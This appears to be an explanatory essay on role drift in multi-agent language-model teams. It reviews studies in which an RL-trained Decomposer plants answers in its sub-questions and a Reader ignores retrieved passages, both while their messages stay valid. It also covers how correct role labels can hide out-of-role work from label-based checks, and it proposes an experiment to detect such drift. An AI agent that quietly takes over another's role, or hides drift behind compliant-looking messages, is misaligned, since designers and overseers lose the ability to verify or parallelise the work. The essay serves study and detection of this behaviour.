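It is also unclear whether people or the detector counted the drifting turns. Wang, Cui and colleagues had people label 500 logs from a pilot but mention no human labels for the main experiment. On labelled test data, the detector scored 0.89 for boundary violations on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most cases and raises few false alarms. If the detector did the counting, RoleFix's results depend on the same software that triggers its repairs. One of the detector's rules looks for the three declared fields, which the first team was not told to write, so that team's count might include missing fields as drift.

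The completion rates are surprisingly high for GPT-4. If the 76.1% covers all 150 tasks, the full system completed about 114, so it must have solved at least 64 of the 100 software problems even if it completed all 50 research assignments. Cemri and colleagues report that HyperAgent, a multi-agent system built for software engineering, solved 25.3% of SWE-bench Lite. RoleFix would therefore have done more than twice as well with an older general-purpose model, and its paper gives no explanation beyond better role discipline.

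## Can an agent do another agent's job inside a valid message, and how would one find out?

An agent can take over another agent's work and still send messages in the expected format. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker showed this in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* with two models that answer questions together.

### A decomposer that plants the answers

The first model, the *Decomposer*, reads a question and some passages with the facts needed to answer it. It then writes two to four simpler questions for the *Solver*, which answers them in order. The Decomposer must not answer any of them. Its prompt uses the example of a question about the population of the country where Mount Everest is. The first simpler question should be which country that is, and the second should be what the population of "#1" is, where "#1" stands for the Solver's first answer. Writing "Nepal" instead of "#1" would break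 the rule.

The Decomposer and the Solver were both small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, but the Decomposer had 14 times as many parameters. Cao and colleagues chose a weak Solver partly because developers often have a strong model plan work for cheaper ones. The weak Solver also increased the pressure towards drift, since it could copy an answer more easily than find one.

The system was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they lead to a reward. The reward depended only on the final answer. Over ten passes through the training data, accuracy rose from about 24% to 55%, but the share of sub-questions that contained an answer rose from 14% to 60%. Much of that rise came in a single pass, when the share tripled. The share at least doubled in each of the three runs.

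In one example, the task was to name another county that borders the county where Imperial is located. The Decomposer first asked where Imperial, Texas, is, but its later questions already named Pecos County, which it had found in the passages. It left the final answer, Crockett County, to the Solver. So the Decomposer can plant the answer to an intermediate step and still leave the Solver something to do.

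Cao and colleagues didn't use a JSON schema, but it is easy to see how little one would have changed. Suppose the Decomposer had to return a list of strings. Both of these invented messages would be valid:

```json
{"questions": ["In which county is Imperial, Texas?",
               "Which other county borders #1?"]}
```

```json
{"questions": ["In which county is Imperial, Texas?",
               "Which other county borders Pecos County, Texas?"]}
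```

A stricter schema could require every question after the first to contain a reference such as "#1". The Decomposer could still pass by writing "#1 (Pecos County, Texas)".

### Holding the Decomposer to its role

Cao and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty they call *Role Anchor*. It compares the model's predictions under the role prompt, which bans answers, with those under a neutral prompt, which asks for sub-questions but leaves out the ban. For a possible next token v after the text h, the role prompt's effect is

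u(v) = log p(v | h, role) − log p(v | h, neutral),

which is positive if the role prompt makes the token more likely. The method takes the five most likely tokens and subtracts their average effect from the effect on each one. The result, ū(v), measures how strongly the role prompt favours a token over the others. The penalty is

L = average of (ū_now(v) − ū_before(v))²

over those five tokens and all positions in the text, where "before" refers to a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the expected reward minus λL, so a larger λ holds the model more tightly to its role.

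Suppose only two tokens matter, "#1" and "Nepal". The probabilities here are invented:

| | Role prompt | Neutral prompt | u | ū |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "#1", before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| "Nepal", before training | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.39 | −1.04 |
| "#1", after training | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| "Nepal", after training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.14 |

The role prompt used to push the model strongly towards "#1" and now barely does, so the penalty is about 0.8.

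Role Anchor protects the role prompt's effect, but an agent can still leave its role. In the example, the odds of "#1" over "Nepal" were originally eight times as high under the role prompt as under the neutral prompt. If training made "Nepal" 90 times as likely as "#1" under the neutral prompt and left that eightfold effect unchanged, "Nepal" would still be about 11 times as likely as "#1" under the role prompt. The penalty would be zero, even though the Decomposer would nearly always write "Nepal".

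This didn't happen in the experiment. With λ set to 1, the share of sub-questions with an answer stayed at about 14%, but accuracy ended at 29.7% instead of 55.0%, a gain of 5.7 points instead of 31.0. Across the three runs, the penalty removed an average of 86% of the gain, with a spread of 19 points. Dividing the average gains gives 82%.

Cao and colleagues use the lost gain to measure how much of the improvement came from drift. This may overestimate drift, because the penalty can also block useful changes that have nothing to do with planting answers. In their comparison of different values of λ, the same setting reached 35% accuracy, which would put the lost gain nearer 65%. Even so, planting answers probably accounts for much of the improvement.

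Cao and colleagues argue for the system that didn't drift, even though someone who only wants correct answers would choose the one that did. They point out that designers also split work for reasons beyond getting the right final answer. A designer may want to run several cheap Solvers in parallel or check each step of the reasoning, and a Decomposer that has already worked out the steps defeats both purposes.

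The experiment shows that a division of labour can fail while agents continue to exchange messages as normal. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary teams, whose developers mostly use off-the-shelf models rather than training them together for a shared reward. The nearest figure comes from a check before training, in which the Decomposer planted answers in 13% of sub-questions with the role prompt and 21% with the neutral one. The role prompt's ban therefore reduced the planting but didn't stop it, at least for a model of this size.

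### A takeover that leaves no trace in the text

A person could spot the planted answers by reading the Decomposer's questions, but reading the messages wouldn't have helped in the second system that Cao and colleagues trained. In that system, one model writes a search query, a search program finds a passage, and a *Reader* is supposed to answer a yes-or-no question from that passage. A schema could limit the Reader's message to a few permitted values. But during training, the Reader came to rely on facts it had already learned, which meant it took over the search's job.

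The researchers discovered this by changing the passage. One question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. They are, because both are in California. The researchers gave the Reader a passage that put Mount Diablo in Nevada and checked whether it now answered no. The Reader followed altered passages like this one 86% of the time before training and 54% of the time after (59% in their results table), which is close to the 50.6% they expected from a Reader that ignored the passages. With Role Anchor, it followed them 87% of the time, but accuracy was 6.7 points lower.

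A similar swap could show who decided on the repair in the login team. The harness could save a run just after the reviewer's comment, then let the engineer continue several times with the original comment and several times with any code removed from it. If the engineer fixes the counter only when the comment includes the code, the reviewer did the engineer's job, even if the log lists the fix as the engineer's. This takes more work than reading the comments, but it measures influence directly.

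### Counting labels in CAMEL

Checking labels takes much less work. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) used labels to look for role flipping in CAMEL's conversations, where the user agent should write "Instruction:" and the assistant should write "Solution:". The paper counted a message as a flip if it contained only the other agent's label, as no flip if it contained both labels, and as an interruption if it contained neither.

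By this measure, 2.94% of conversations had a flip. These conversations averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 overall, and a flip rarely came within the first six messages. In every flip, the user agent wrote solutions, although CAMEL's developers had described assistants that gave instructions. Assistant flips may be absent partly because CAMEL's harness ended a conversation when the assistant gave instructions.

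Das and colleagues' rule for messages with both labels can miss a flip. For example, an assistant might write "Solution:" and a working trading bot, followed by "Instruction: now test it on last year's prices." The assistant has started to direct the user, but the message counts as normal under the rule.

Interruptions are a larger gap, because they appeared in 26% of conversations, about nine times as many as had flips, and the rule can't show whose work they contain. Many were only apologies or praise, but they may be an early sign of a flip. Of the conversations with an interruption, 8.22% also had a flip, which implies a rate of about 1% in the rest. The interruption came first in 88.8% of the conversations that had both.

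The rule also misses an agent that does the wrong job under the right label. In one published example, a social media manager instructs a zoologist. The manager copies the zoologist's list of guest speakers word for word and labels it "Solution:", which counts as a flip. The zoologist then suggests ways to collect feedback from fans, although the manager hasn't asked for this yet. Choosing the next step is the manager's job, but the rule doesn't count this as a flip because the zoologist's message begins with "Solution:". The lapse is minor, since the original task mentioned fan feedback and someone had to restart the conversation. Still, the 2.94% figure measures how often agents swap labels, and the rate of swapped work could be quite different.

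Searching for other words doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues measured how often all three agents in a mathematics team gave their own final answer. In teams with role prompts, this happened in 0% to 24% of first rounds under two strict definitions of giving an answer, and in 33% to 89% under a loose definition that also counted words such as "therefore".

### A plan with no field for the answer

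The same study comes closest to testing whether a schema prevents drift or hides it. A planner breaks down a competition problem, an executor solves it, and a reviewer decides whether to submit the answer. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary role prompts, one prompt without roles shared by all three agents, and typed messages in which the planner's schema has no field for a final answer. A language model also judged, for a sample of first rounds, whether the agents really divided the work. The ranges cover three models.

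| Version | Planner gives a final answer | Judge finds no division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| No roles | 89–98% | 86–100% |
| Role prompts | 0–18% | 0% |
| Typed messages | 0% | 7–19% |

With typed messages, the planner sometimes solved the problem without stating the answer, which looks like concealment. The schema also did slightly worse than the role prompts on the judge's measure.

The evidence is weak, though. The judge read 73 runs with typed messages and 42 with role prompts, so 7% and 19% represent only a few cases per model. The judge could also infer which version it was reading. And the typed version gave the executor less of the shared history, so the schema wasn't the only difference.

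The schema also had little drift to prevent. With role prompts alone, the planner never gave a final answer in the first round on two of the three models, and did so in 18% of first rounds on the third, gpt-oss-120b. Testing whether the schema prevents drift requires a team that drifts often enough without it for an improvement to show.

Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed any of this, because removing the roles left the accuracy of the first submitted answer about the same on two of the models and raised it by five points on gpt-oss-120b.

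### Five versions of one team

No published study seems to have varied the message format step by step while measuring whose work the messages contain. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) compared typed and free-text messages on eleven models, but it measured whether messages reached the right agent. Each agent has a coded message that only one other agent can decode, so no agent could do another's decoding. Typed messages didn't reliably improve delivery. With 25 agents in a line, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 55% of the time with typed messages and 96% with free text. With the agents arranged around a central one, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 100% of the time with typed messages and 85% with free text.

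*MAS-PromptBench* (2026) compares three message formats. Automatic tuning of the agents' prompts raised scores by 1.6 points with free text, 2.4 with a few prescribed slots and 4.3 with JSON-style messages, but these scores don't show which agent did which part of the work. The two studies of role fields do measure drift, but neither Shekkizhar and colleagues nor Maliha and colleagues report a run that used JSON without a role field.

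A better test could run the login team in five versions:

| Version | Message format | Who states the role | Who can edit the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | None | Nobody | Every agent |
| Schema only | Schema without a role field | Nobody | Every agent |
| Software role | Schema with a role field | Software | Every agent |
| Agent role | Schema with a role field | The agent | Every agent |
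| Agent role plus permissions | Schema with a role field | The agent | Only the engineer |

Comparing the free-text and schema-only conditions would show the effect of the format alone. If the software inserts the role before the model writes its comment, comparing the schema-only and software-role conditions would show what a reminder of the role adds.

The results should be nearly the same whether the software or the agent fills in the role field, because words the software inserts influence the rest of a message just as the model's own words do. Any difference would come mainly from agents that name the wrong role or describe their own role differently. Letting the agent fill in the field is still useful, because a field filled in by software can't show that an agent has lost track of its role.

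Restricting which agents can edit files tests whether drift moves from files to comments. Suppose that with the agent role alone, the reviewer edits the code itself in 15% of runs and puts a patch in its comments in another 10%. If the restriction reduces edits to 0% and patches in comments stay at 10%, it has prevented some drift, but if those patches rise to 25%, the drift has only moved to the comments.

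The model, role prompts, tasks and number of turns should stay the same throughout, and every agent should have room to reason before it fills in the fields. The tasks should include defects that a reviewer could repair in a few lines, or there will be too few opportunities for drift. The researchers have to define drift before they start. For example, they could allow the reviewer to name the faulty line and explain what goes wrong, but count it as drift if the reviewer supplies code that the engineer could paste in.

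Length limits also need care. Yang and colleagues stopped an early run after finding that 74% of the typed messages their software had rejected were cut off at the token limit. They doubled the limit before the main experiment, but 8% to 17% of the typed runs still never finished, depending on the model. When the researchers left out the unfinished runs, typed messages seemed to improve accuracy on all three models. When they counted those runs as failures, accuracy fell on one model and didn't change significantly on the other two. A test of drift should also report unfinished runs, since the agents that struggle with the format may be the ones that drift.

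### Judging the work without the labels

Before anyone judges the comments, software should remove the role fields, sender names, JSON and phrases such as "as the reviewer". The judges then compare the remaining text with the three role descriptions and decide which role's work it contains. They should also guess which version of the team each text came from. If they guess better than chance, some trace of the format remains and could influence their verdicts.

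If the judge is a language model, people should check a good number of its verdicts. Yang and colleagues compared one of their automatic measures with hand-assigned labels and found 97% agreement on the first 30 messages but only 90% after 72.

The researchers can then put the labels back and compare them with the verdicts. Suppose each version produces 160 reviews, and 32 of the free-text reviews (20%) do the engineer's work. The table shows three possible results for the agent-role version. All the numbers are invented.

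| Role field and content | Prevention | Concealment | Visible drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reviewer", does the reviewer's work | 144 | 127 | 126 |
| "Reviewer", does the engineer's work | 12 | 31 | 6 |
| Another role, does the reviewer's work | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Another role, does the engineer's work | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Total that do the engineer's work | 14 (9%) | 32 (20%) | 32 (20%) |

In the prevention column, out-of-role work falls from 20% to 9%, so the structure has changed what the reviewer does. In the concealment column, the rate is the same as with free text, but nearly all the out-of-role reviews have the correct label. In the visible drift column, the rate is also unchanged, but most of the out-of-role reviews can be identified from the role field, so a simple program could catch 26 of the 32.

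Someone who checked only the labels would rank these results in the wrong order. The role field is correct in 158 of 160 reviews under concealment, 156 under prevention and 132 under visible drift, so the team that hides its drift would appear to stay in role most often.

The result probably depends on why the agent drifts. A customer agent that welcomes itself to the hotel seems to have lost track of whom it represents. Stating the role just before the message could correct that, so I expect it would prevent some drift of this kind. A reviewer that includes a patch may know that it is the reviewer and include the code because it helps the team finish. A role field gives it no reason to stop, since the field is already correct. The Decomposer's training rewarded this second kind of drift. Its later behaviour isn't direct evidence about untrained teams, but agents in those teams also have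 an incentive to be useful.

The test should therefore include both tasks where a takeover harms the agent's own side, such as a negotiation, and tasks where it helps the team, such as a code review. A role field that prevents takeovers in the negotiation might have no effect in the review.

### How many conversations would be enough?

Suppose the researchers want to tell a drift rate of 9% from one of 20%. The lower figure is the echoing rate that Shekkizhar and colleagues found with a role field, and the higher one is an assumption. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and requires an 80% chance of finding one that does. With p₁ = 0.09 and p₂ = 0.20, the number of conversations for each version of the team is roughly

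n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
= 7.84 × (0.0819 + 0.16) / 0.0121
≈ 157.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, split between the two directions, and the 0.84 from the 80% requirement. A slightly more exact formula gives 160 conversations per version, or 800 for all five. Each conversation counts once, however many messages it contains, because messages in the same conversation influence each other.

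Detecting a smaller effect would take many more conversations. If the higher rate were 16%, about the midpoint of the echoing rates for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 without a role field, each version would need about 350. Comparing the four pairs of neighbouring versions also makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for this raises the original 160 to about 230.

Judges' mistakes make the rates look more alike. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the conversations with drift and wrongly flags 5% of the others. True rates of 9% and 20% would then be measured as about 13% and 22%. Each version would need about 260 conversations, even without the correction for several comparisons.

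Concealment is harder to establish than prevention because it requires evidence that two rates are about the same. If drift appeared in 20% of 160 conversations for each version, the true rates could still differ by about nine points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 490 conversations per version, three times as many as the test for prevention.
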